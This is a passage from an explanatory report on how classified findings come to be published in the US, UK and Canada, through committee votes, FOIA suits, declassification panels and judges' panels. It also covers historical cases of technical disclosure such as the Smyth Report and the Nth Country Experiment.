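The House committee apparently first used clause 11(g) to publish a classified document in 2018, during a dispute over an investigation of President Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI had obtained warrants from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser. Republican staff for the committee's chairman, Devin Nunes, wrote a four-page memo accusing the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading the court. Democrats on the committee wrote a ten-page reply.

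On January 29, 2018, the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee voted to publish its own memo and rejected a motion to publish the Democratic one alongside it. Two days later, the FBI said it had "grave concerns" about facts missing from the Republican memo. Trump approved its release anyway, and the committee published it on February 2.

On February 5 the committee voted unanimously to release the Democratic memo. This time Trump held it back. His counsel wrote on February 9 that the memo contained sensitive passages and asked the Democrats to revise it with the Justice Department. The committee published a redacted version on February 24. By then the Republican account had gone 22 days without a similarly detailed official rebuttal.

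Under the House procedure, any member can force a vote on a document, but the majority decides which one to publish and when, and no rule requires it to release the other party's account at the same time. If the president belongs to the majority's party, he can approve one account immediately and delay the other. The House designed the procedure for disputes with the president, but a committee majority and the president used it to publish over the FBI's objections.

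Neither memo was a reliable guide to the warrants; readers needed the applications themselves or an account from someone with no stake in the result. The Justice Department released redacted copies of the applications in July 2018, after requests and lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act. They included a long footnote in which the FBI told the court that the person behind some of its evidence was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. The Republican memo had given readers a different impression. But in December 2019 the department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, which badly undermined the Democrats' assurance that officials had not abused the surveillance law.

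### Reading a secret into the record

A legislator who can't win a committee vote has some constitutional protection for acting alone. Under the Speech or Debate Clause, members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel, an Alaska Democrat, tested the clause's limits with the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret Defense Department history of American decision-making on Vietnam.

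On the night of June 29, 1971, while the government was trying to stop newspapers from publishing the Papers, Gravel convened the Senate's Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds, which he chaired. He read extensively from a copy and placed all 47 volumes in the public record. He explained that the cost of the war affected the money available for public buildings. The government called the meeting unauthorised, but a federal judge declined to examine whether the subject fell within the subcommittee's remit. Gravel also arranged for Beacon Press, a small publisher owned by a religious association, to print the Papers as a book.

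A grand jury summoned Leonard Rodberg, who had joined Gravel's staff on the day of the meeting, and Gravel went to court to protect him. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court had "no doubt" that the senator could not face questions or prosecution over what had happened at the meeting. It extended the same protection to aides because a modern legislator can't work without them.

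The protection covers only legislative work. The Court held that it did not cover the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not essential to the Senate's deliberations. The clause also does not excuse a crime committed to obtain a document. Gravel was willing to assume that prosecutors could have charged him if he had stolen the Papers and the theft was a crime.

The Court also allowed a grand jury to ask where the documents came from if the answer was relevant to someone else's crime. A senator who is safe from prosecution may therefore still have to expose the employee who supplied the secret. Justice Potter Stewart objected that officials who feared for their jobs would stop confiding in legislators. The Court did not decide what would happen if a whole chamber, instead of one member, ordered publication.

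The words "any other Place" still allow a member's own chamber to punish the member. The Senate did not punish Gravel, but the intelligence committees' rules are now much stricter. Under the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), section 8 is the only way to make the committee's classified information public. Members of the House Intelligence Committee take a secrecy oath that allows disclosure only when the committee or the House authorises it.

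In practice, chambers have been reluctant to punish members for disclosing classified information. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. The House ethics committee criticised the disclosure but did not penalise him, because it considered the rules unclear. Legislators who disclose secrets might still lose a committee seat, and agencies may brief them less candidly.

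### Senator Wyden's hints

Senator Ron Wyden, who later pressed for the Khashoggi assessment, tried to warn the public without revealing classified information. As a member of the intelligence committee, he knew that the surveillance court had secretly allowed bulk collection of phone records under the Patriot Act. In May 2011, as the Senate prepared to renew the law, he said that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted it, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Senator Mark Udall gave similar warnings. The Senate renewed the law that day by 72 votes to 23.

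Outsiders could tell from the hints that there was something to look for. The *New York Times* sued the government in 2011 to obtain the secret interpretation and lost the following May. But voters who heard Wyden could not tell whether he meant phone records, medical files or something else, and Wyden could not answer anyone who accused him of exaggerating.

On March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier and knew the answer was false. His staff asked Clapper's office to correct it, but the office did not do so publicly until after the program leaked that June. Clapper then apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer.

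Wyden could have described the program on the Senate floor without fear of prosecution. But he would have broken the Senate's rules and risked his place on the committee, where he had learned of the program. A vote under section 8 would have required the support of colleagues who mostly approved of the program. He could do little more than hint, and his hint did not give the public enough information to act on.

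### Leaks

The whistleblower complaints described earlier are lawful because they go to inspectors general and the intelligence committees. An employee who gives classified documents to a newspaper has no comparable protection.

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had worked on the Pentagon Papers, copied them and gave them to the *New York Times*, which began publishing them on June 13, 1971. The government obtained a temporary court order halting publication. On June 30, the day after Gravel's reading, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *New York Times v. United States* that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

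The ruling protects newspapers from censorship in advance, but not necessarily from prosecution afterwards. Some justices in the majority suggested that charges might be possible. The ruling also does not protect the source. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison under the Espionage Act and other laws, until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary of his psychiatrist's office. American courts have not allowed leakers charged under the Act to argue in their defense that the public needed the information. The government did not declassify the Pentagon Papers in full until 2011.

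Officials moved much faster after the leaks by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency. On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret order from the surveillance court that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Clapper confirmed the program the next day and declassified some details. On July 31 his office released another of the court's orders and the papers officials had used to brief Congress on the program in 2009 and 2011. In August it published a 2011 opinion by the court that found part of another program unconstitutional. The office made several more releases that year and set up a website for them.

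These declassifications gave readers information that the leaked documents alone could not: the government's legal arguments, its account of its own violations and the court's criticism. They also let Wyden and his colleagues discuss the program openly. Clapper, the official responsible for protecting the phone program, told the *Daily Beast* in 2014 that the government should have been open about it from the start. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that year that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

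Snowden also took many documents unrelated to Americans' phone records. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to privacy, and that the damage was severe. His defenders dispute parts of that report. But journalists published details of foreign intelligence operations, and the benefits of revealing one domestic program do not justify those disclosures. The Justice Department charged Snowden under the Espionage Act in June 2013, and he has lived in Russia since.

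### The case against publishing without consent

Ford's letter to the Church Committee is still a good statement of the case against publication. He had already given the committee the records, so it could propose legislation, and the Justice Department could prosecute anyone who had broken the law. Publication would also let foreign intelligence services read the report, and their analysts might identify people whom the committee had tried to disguise. Publication is irreversible, whereas a committee that wrongly withholds a report can still publish it later.

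Those who decide to publish usually know less about the danger than the agency that objects. The four words about Egyptian communications looked harmless to Pike's committee. A leaker is often in a worse position to judge the danger, because he may have seen only part of a program and has nobody with full knowledge to argue against him. Exposure can also get people killed. In December 1975 gunmen murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, after a magazine and a local newspaper had printed his name. Neither congressional committee had named him, but his death had shown that the risk was real by the time the House voted on Pike's report five weeks later.

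A leaker also has no mandate. Millions of people hold American security clearances, and they disagree about what the public ought to know. If each of them could publish whatever seemed important, no secret would be safe, including those that nearly everyone wants kept. Whoever leaked the Pike report overrode a vote of the House as well as the president's wishes. People who want Congress to have more control over secrecy have particular reason to object to that leak.

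A committee has a much better claim to decide, but Ford's constitutional objection applies to it too. Passing a law takes both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, whereas section 8 lets one chamber alone release a secret. A release can also deprive future committees of information, as Pike found when the documents stopped arriving. Foreign governments may share less if they believe American politicians will publish what they provide. The 2018 memos showed that a majority may also publish for partisan advantage.

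These objections are very strong against releasing names, methods and whole collections of raw documents. They are weaker against releasing only a finding, especially after a committee has heard the agency's concerns and removed the most dangerous details, as Church's committee did. Section 8 provides for that kind of hearing and leaves the decision to elected officials who have seen the evidence. If senators never use it, a finding that the executive is determined to hide is more likely to come out through someone like Snowden, who decided alone what to take.

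## Who decides when release is refused

When officials refuse to release a classified finding, some people can ask a judge or a panel to overrule them, while others can only object. American citizens have better formal rights of appeal than most legislators do. A citizen can sue for a secret report, but a senator on the intelligence committee who has read it and wants it published has to persuade colleagues or the president.

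### Freedom of information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone can ask an American executive agency for its records. The Act does not cover Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers. An agency has 20 working days to answer, plus ten more in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester must first appeal within the agency, which has another 20 working days to decide. The requester can then sue in a federal district court. The requester can also sue if the agency misses its deadline, as agencies often do with complicated requests.

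People who would rather not sue can ask the government's freedom of information ombudsman to mediate, though the ombudsman cannot order an agency to release anything. The ombudsman handled 6,061 cases in fiscal year 2025 and closed 99% within 90 days, according to the Office of Government Information Services' *OGIS Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report Now Available* (2026).

The Act has nine exemptions, and agencies mostly use four of them to withhold findings. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as the National Security Act's provision on intelligence sources and methods, which the Supreme Court interpreted very broadly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Agencies often cite both exemptions for the same passage because Exemption 3 does not require them to show that the passage is properly classified.

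Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside sources. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm, but the information must still be commercial. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that data on the make-up of government contractors' workforces was not commercial, and the ruling became final that December, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In* (2026). An agency's own conclusion about a company's product does not come from the company, so the exemption should cover only the parts that would reveal the company's data.

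Exemption 5 covers internal advice that officials give before the government makes a decision. An agency can use it to withhold a finding that contains no secrets, by describing the document as a draft or as advice to a policymaker. The agency must usually release the facts in the document unless they are inseparable from the advice, and the protection for deliberations ends after 25 years. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing a document, unless another law forbids its release.

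#### How judges review a refusal

Judges originally had little power over classified records. In 1971 Patsy Mink, a Democratic representative from Hawaii, and 32 colleagues sued for secret reports on a planned underground nuclear test in Alaska. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1973, holding that the Freedom of Information Act did not let judges question whether officials had classified a document correctly. Congress changed the Act the next year, over President Ford's veto. Judges now decide afresh whether a document was classified correctly, the agency has to justify its refusal, and the judge may read the document in private.

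Because requesters can hardly argue about pages they have never seen, judges have been able since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) to make an agency produce an index that lists each withheld record or passage, the exemption claimed and the reason for it. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so someone who wants a finding can argue for release of the conclusion without the evidence behind it. But an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, in which case it does not have to produce an index.

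Judges still seldom overrule an agency on national security. They give "substantial weight" to its sworn statements and generally accept a prediction of harm if it is logical or plausible. They have a decent reason to defer, since a judge may not know that a date or place name would expose an informant. But deferring also means the officials who refused the request supply most of the evidence on whether they were right.

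An agency has a weaker case for withholding a secret if officials have already discussed it in public. The *New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to obtain the Justice Department's legal opinion on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who died in a drone strike in Yemen in 2011. They lost in the district court in January 2013. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in April 2014, partly because officials had publicly defended such killings with the same legal reasoning. A redacted version of the opinion came out that June. A leak does not weaken the agency's case in this way, because the courts count only official disclosures.

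Britain and Canada also have freedom of information laws. Britain's law does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, and other public bodies can refuse to release anything those agencies supplied, however strong the public interest. Canada's information commissioner has been able to order disclosure since 2019, but the government can challenge an order in the Federal Court.

#### The memo on Tren de Aragua

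In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, without ordinary hearings. The Act requires an invasion or incursion by a foreign nation or government, and Trump's proclamation claimed that the Venezuelan government was directing the gang. On April 7 the National Intelligence Council concluded in a classified memo that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed because they believed some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

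Newspapers reported the council's conclusion later that month. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, the advocacy group where Lauren Harper works, requested the memo under the Act. On May 5, four weeks after the council finished the memo, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released it with some passages blacked out. The public got the finding, the main reasons for it and the FBI's dissent while courts were still hearing challenges to the deportations.

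The release was so quick mainly because nobody had to sue. The office could have cited Exemption 1 and probably spent a year or more in court. It may have seen little point in fighting because the conclusion had already leaked, but it has not given a full explanation. The following week, Director Gabbard dismissed the council's two leaders. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics suspected she was punishing the two leaders for the memo.

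#### The suit for the full detention report

The ACLU lost when it sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Senate committee's full report on CIA detention. The Act covers only "agency records". Several agencies had copies, but in May 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the report was still a congressional record. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The court relied mainly on a June 2009 letter in which the committee's leaders set the terms for working in the CIA's building and insisted that anything their staff wrote there would belong to Congress, even after the investigation ended. Senator Feinstein had encouraged officials to use their copies widely, but the court did not think she had given up the committee's control. The judges did not have to consider whether publishing the report would harm national security.

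Courts apply the same rule to much older reports. In 1967 Israeli forces attacked the *USS Liberty*, an American spy ship, and killed 34 people. The House Appropriations Committee wrote a report that touched on the attack, and the National Security Agency kept a copy. Kinnucan sued for that copy, and her lawyers argued that the agency had obtained it for its official duties (Kinnucan 2025, *New Appeals Briefs Filed in USS Liberty FOIA Lawsuit*). An appeals court ruled against her in August 2026 (Bublé 2026, *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*). A committee that wants citizens to be able to request its report from an agency should therefore give up control of the agency's copy in writing.

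### Mandatory declassification review

A requester can instead ask for a mandatory declassification review under the Obama administration's executive order. The agency must reconsider whether the information still needs to be secret, but does not have to release anything. The Congressional Research Service says American citizens, permanent residents and organisations can use this route. It suits people who already know which document they want. Requesters cannot use it for the files of the sitting president's staff, and they must choose between this review and a freedom of information request for the same document. Appeals ultimately go to a panel of officials instead of a judge.

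According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), a requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel after the agency's final refusal, if the agency has not made an initial decision within a year, or if it has not answered an internal appeal within 180 days. Requesters have deadlines too. The FBI received one requester's internal appeal in August 2021 and did not answer it within 180 days, which gave the requester 60 days to go to the panel. The requester missed that deadline, and the panel turned them away by letter, although the internal appeal was still open at the FBI.

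The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA secrets. All of them work for the executive branch, but the panel decides by majority, and the agency that refused release has at most one vote. The panel's decision binds the whole government unless the president reverses it. An agency head has 60 days to request a reversal, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *9/11 Commission Records Declassified by the ISCAP* (2021). A requester who loses has no further appeal.

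Requesters who get a decision usually obtain more information. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents, according to ISOO. It released 20 documents in full and six in part, and upheld the agency's refusal on seven. The National Security Archive's blog Unredacted reports a similar rate for the panel's first two decades, when it released more information from over 1,800 of roughly 2,400 documents. Officials from other agencies evidently find many refusals hard to defend. But most of these documents were decades old, so the figures are weak evidence of how the panel would treat a finding from last year.

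The delay makes this route almost useless for a current debate. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (2019) reported that its backlog had grown from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, while its yearly decisions fell from 49 to 24. In fiscal year 2024, the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. That reduced the backlog by 24, and at that rate the panel would need about 50 years to clear the roughly 1,200 appeals still waiting. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* shows that on August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents from the files of a former FBI official in response to appeal 2008-026. It also shows that the panel upheld two CIA refusals to confirm or deny that records existed.

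Critics have also complained that the panel's decisions had little effect beyond the documents under review. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) argued that the panel published no real explanation of its reasoning and that agencies could keep classifying similar information. ISOO's reforms of August 2026 address this by making each decision a precedent that agencies must include in their classification guides. Staff will also look for cases that could settle many others.

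Another reform, which requesters may like less, lets the panel send back appeals that reached it because an agency had missed a deadline. These make up more than half of the waiting appeals. An agency that failed to make an initial decision within a year then gets another year to make one. This may shorten the panel's list, and some requesters will get an answer sooner, but the notice sets no penalty for an agency that misses the second deadline.

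### The board that can only recommend

When release of a record is refused, a congressional committee responsible for the subject, or any of its members, can ask the Public Interest Declassification Board to review it. The board's nine members, five appointed by the president and four by the party leaders in Congress, can read the classified record and judge whether it should stay secret.

Congress made the board only an adviser to the president, which avoided a fight over who controls secrets. When senators asked it in 2006 to review the redactions in two reports on Iraq, the board replied that it could not start without the White House's approval. Congress removed that requirement in 2007. The board's legal authority later ran out, and in December 2019 Congress had to pass a provision, reproduced in the U.S. Code, under which the board was "deemed to not have terminated."

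The board's campaign for records of the September 11 attacks shows how little force a recommendation has. In 2021 it urged President Biden to release several of them. It also filed an ordinary request for mandatory review of a 7,000-word summary of the al-Qaeda material in presidents' daily intelligence briefings. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026), a post on the board's blog, explains that the board chose the summary because reviewing all the briefings would have involved far more material and several agencies. The board appealed to the panel in 2022 and had to wait like other requesters. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Backlogs, Bottlenecks, and Delay* (2025) reported that the appeal was still undecided more than three years later.

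On June 30, 2026, the board wrote to President Trump, and the National Security Council told the panel to review the records. The summary came out 73 days after the letter, on September 11, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, along with notes of interviews with five former officials, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026).

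The board is still active. It received requests from both chambers of Congress, and in May 2026 its members voted to send the president recommendations on a set of classified records, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Executive Session held on May 20, 2026* (2026). At a November meeting, five members discussed congressional requests (brogers, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*, 2026). The term of one of the five, Carmen Medina, had ended in October, and the terms of two others end on January 3, 2027, according to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*. Members can stay for up to a year until they are replaced, so the board should not run short of members immediately.

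### The Kennedy records board

Congress has previously given outsiders more power than this. In 1992, after Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived suspicions about President Kennedy's assassination, it passed a law to open the government's records of it. The law created a review board of five private citizens that could decide for itself whether to release a record. The president nominated the members, partly from names suggested by associations of historians, archivists and lawyers, and the Senate confirmed them.

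The law also presumed that every record should be public, and an agency that wanted a delay had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the harm from release outweighed the public interest. If the board ruled against an agency, only the president could overrule it on executive branch records, and had to do so personally, within 30 days and with a written explanation. The FBI appealed against some early rulings, but President Clinton overruled none. By the time the board closed in 1998, the collection had grown to more than four million pages.

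The law required full release by October 2017 unless the president certified that releasing a record would still cause serious harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed some releases at the agencies' request, and by then there was no board to object. Trump ordered the remaining records released in January 2025.

Even a board with the power to decide depends on agencies to tell it what records they have. In November 2026 the House oversight committee accused the CIA of concealing for years how closely it had watched Lee Harvey Oswald before the Kennedy assassination. UA.News' *US House committee accuses CIA of concealing data on Oswald* reported that the committee had used nearly 100,000 pages declassified after Trump's order and found that one CIA officer had served as the agency's contact with congressional investigators in 1978 without telling them about his own role in the events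 they were studying.

### Canada's panels of judges

Canada has twice used retired judges to settle disputes between Parliament and the government over documents. Both times, the governing party held a minority of seats, and the House of Commons had ordered the government to hand the documents over.

The first dispute was over papers about prisoners whom Canadian soldiers had transferred to the Afghan authorities, who were accused of torturing them. In December 2009 the House ordered Prime Minister Stephen Harper's government to produce the papers uncensored, but it refused, citing national security. In April 2010 the Speaker, Peter Milliken, ruled that the House had the right to order the documents and that the refusal appeared to breach its privileges. He gave the parties two weeks to find a way for members to see the papers safely.

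Three of the four parties signed a deal that June; the New Democrats thought it too restrictive and stayed out. A small group of members swore an oath of secrecy, read the papers and decided which information was relevant. A panel of former judges then decided how much of it the public could see, using redactions or summaries where necessary. The government had to accept the panel's decisions. In June 2011 it published about 4,000 of an estimated 40,000 pages. By then Harper had won a majority, and his government ended the process before the members had finished.

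The second dispute began after two scientists lost their jobs at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which had sent samples of Ebola and other viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In June 2021 the House ordered the public health agency to produce its records on the matter. The government offered the uncensored records to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, but the opposition refused because the committee answers to the prime minister. The House then summoned the agency's president, Iain Stewart, for a public reprimand, the first for someone outside Parliament in more than a century. The government asked a court to block the order, but dropped the case when an election ended that Parliament.

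The parties agreed on a similar arrangement in 2022. The papers came out in February 2024 and contained the security service's conclusion that one of the scientists, Xiangguo Qiu, had intentionally passed scientific information to China. The members who had read the uncensored versions, including one from the governing party, thought that most of the earlier redactions had protected the health agency from embarrassment rather than protecting national security.

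The judges were fairly quick. The panel on the Afghan papers reported ten months after the first deal, and the Winnipeg papers appeared about 16 months after the second. Getting the government to accept a panel took longer in the Winnipeg case. Retired judges also have an advantage over a minister because they have no career or policy to defend. The weakness of the Canadian model is that a majority government can vote down the order that would force it to negotiate.

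### When legislators have no appeal

American courts try to stay out of this kind of dispute. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's requests for warrantless wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The appeals court twice declined to side with either branch. It told them to negotiate and suggested that the subcommittee's staff inspect a sample of the documents, with a judge available to settle some disagreements. The parties eventually settled.

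A committee could still spend years in court over a subpoena. The Senate has a statute for enforcing its subpoenas, but it does not cover an official who refuses on behalf of the executive branch. An individual legislator is usually in a worse position, because courts rarely let one member sue over the powers of Congress as a whole. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the exemptions are no reason to withhold information from Congress, but the Justice Department applies this rule to chambers and committees, not to members asking on their own.

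Even when the law requires publication, legislators may be able to do little more than write letters. In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued an opinion criticising how the FBI searched Americans' communications. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported that Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained in October that the government had missed a September 13 legal deadline to release it. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee had asked for publication by May, also without success.

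The table lists the main routes in the three countries, including those that end with a minister, a prime minister or a president. "None" in the last column means there is no formal appeal, though legislators can still use publicity, budgets or votes.

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Does the decision bind? | Time | Further appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US freedom of information request | Anyone | Agency, then a federal judge | Yes | Weeks to several years | Higher courts |
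| US mandatory declassification review | Citizens, permanent residents and US organisations | Agency, then the appeals panel | Yes | Up to 18 months at the agency if it meets its deadlines, then often years | President, but only for the agency |
| Public Interest Declassification Board | President, relevant committees and their members | President | The board's advice does not | No deadline for the president | None |
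| Kennedy records board (1994–1998) | Applied to all assassination records | Board | Yes | Four years for the whole collection | President, for executive branch records |
| Canadian panels of former judges | Parties that signed the deal | Panel | Yes | About 10 to 16 months after the deal | None |
| Vote to publish by the US Senate or House | Intelligence committee majority | Full chamber, if the president objects | Yes, under the chamber's rules | About a month in the Senate; the House can stall | None |
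| US intelligence committee's request for information | Committee | Executive branch, in practice | Disputed | No deadline | None in the statute; a subpoena may lead to court |
| US covert action notice limited to eight leaders | Other committee members want access | President | Yes | Renewable every 180 days | None |
| US intelligence whistleblower's complaint | Intelligence employees and contractors | Inspector general | Yes, on whether it is an urgent concern | 14 days | None; the statute bars court review |
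| Single member of Congress who wants a finding published | Member | Committee majority | Yes, under the chamber's rules | Committee vote within five days, for intelligence committee members | None |
| UK committee's request for information | Intelligence and Security Committee | Secretary of state | Yes | No deadline | None |
| UK committee's report | Intelligence and Security Committee | Prime minister | Yes | Ten working days by convention | None |
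| Canadian committee's request for information | National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | Minister | Yes | No fixed limit | None |
| Canadian committee's report | National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | Prime minister | Yes | Under three months for the 2024 report | None |

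## Earlier cases of dangerous technical findings

Most of the disputes described so far were about what a government had done or what its spies had learned. A technical finding carries a different risk, because the evidence for it may also be a set of instructions. To prove that a virus can spread more easily, for example, scientists may have to explain how they altered it. Since 1945, American officials have tried several ways of releasing technical conclusions without the instructions.

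### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, six days after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, the United States government published a book-length account of how it had developed the weapon through the Manhattan Project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the account at the request of the project's director, General Leslie Groves.

Smyth wrote in his preface to the report that citizens could decide national policy wisely only if they were informed, and he hoped that scientists and engineers would explain the facts to everyone else. Groves, however, wanted the report to limit what people said. Reporters would soon be questioning the project's many former workers, who needed to know what they could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report, but Groves's foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked prosecution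 under the Espionage Act.

Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, edited and censored the draft with two assistants. He and Smyth agreed on a written test for what to include. A piece of information had to be important for understanding the project or useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could work it out from what they knew, once they learned that the project had succeeded.
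- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- A group of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The last condition is the most useful because it is based on how much work publishing a secret would save a rival. The report covered nuclear physics at length and outlined how the project had produced its uranium and plutonium. It left out the bomb's design, most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed when he read the draft, but Groves persuaded him that releasing this much would help protect the rest. President Truman approved publication on August 9.

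The Soviet government had typeset a Russian translation by mid-November and printed about 30,000 copies in January 1946. Soviet scientists consulted the report when they ran into obstacles. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which by-products of fission suppress the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Groves had that sentence cut from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. They had evidently compared the two editions, and the cut probably drew their attention to the problem.

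Americans soon argued over whether the report had been a mistake. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, thought the details were invaluable to any country starting out, because nothing helps a new research program more than knowing which approaches will work. He still thought publication was wise on balance, because total silence would have led to worse leaks. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist von Hippel argues that other countries had to fill in the details themselves, and that the Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall.

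Von Hippel is right about the design, which the Smyth Report left out. But Goldschmidt was talking about the time a program loses on methods that fail, and the report must have saved the Soviet Union some of that time. It is hard to say how much, because spies were also telling Moscow what the Americans were doing.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had nuclear weapons, and American analysts called the question of which country would be next the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964 the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how hard it would be for another country to design a bomb. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to try to design one using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

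The laboratory worried that its weapons designers would give answers away through raised eyebrows or surprised expressions, so it isolated the three physicists and made them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969). The physicists could request calculations and experiments, but the staff volunteered no information. James Frank, who introduced the later briefings, compared the staff to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the traveller is heading the wrong way.

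The physicists submitted their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing up the design. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki, although a simpler uranium bomb would have taken less time. In April 1967 the laboratory held a hypothetical test, and the committee gave them a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". According to the National Security Archive, Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima weapon. Their bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in a truck.

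The experiment covered only the design of a bomb. It left out engineering and fabrication, as well as plutonium production, which would have required a reactor and processing plants costing an estimated $60 million. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment did show that a government with money and a few good physicists could design a bomb without stealing any secrets.

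The physicists worked from public sources, but the law treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so they needed security clearances to work on their own ideas. Officials left two facts unclassified, that the experiment had taken place using only open sources and that it had succeeded. Frank told his audiences that "almost any elaboration" of those facts was secret.

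Some legislators could learn much more. Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, other agencies, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which then oversaw nuclear matters for Congress. In December 1969, the committee also received the secret report on the briefings, with a cover sheet for all 18 members to initial.

The public waited decades for an official account, even though no secrecy rule protected the basic finding. The National Security Archive first obtained the 1967 summary report in the 1990s and publicised it in 2003. In January 2025 it posted the 1969 report, with most of the contents blacked out. The Energy Department still withholds the conclusions about whether the design was practical, along with most of the design and the bibliography. The bibliography lists only unclassified works, but a bomb designer could use it to identify which of thousands of publications were worth reading.

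The reviewers were not entirely consistent. The summary report reveals that the physicists chose plutonium implosion and explains why, but the same information does not appear in the released parts of the 1969 report. The National Security Archive, which campaigns for declassification, has appealed against those deletions. It does not object to protecting the design itself, and its *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) concedes that releasing such information "requires the utmost caution".

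### The H-bomb article

In 1979 the government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article on the basic principles of the hydrogen bomb's design. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with an economics degree and five undergraduate science courses, had worked out the principles himself after six months of visiting weapons plants and interviewing officials with the Energy Department's permission. The magazine wanted to show that nuclear secrecy did not work and kept voters out of an important debate. Its editors sent the department a draft for comment but refused to remove the parts the department considered secret.

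The government sued on March 8, and Warren (1979) ruled in its favor on March 28 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Goldschmidt had the same concern about the Smyth Report. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, so the knowledge that other countries lacked evidently had some value.

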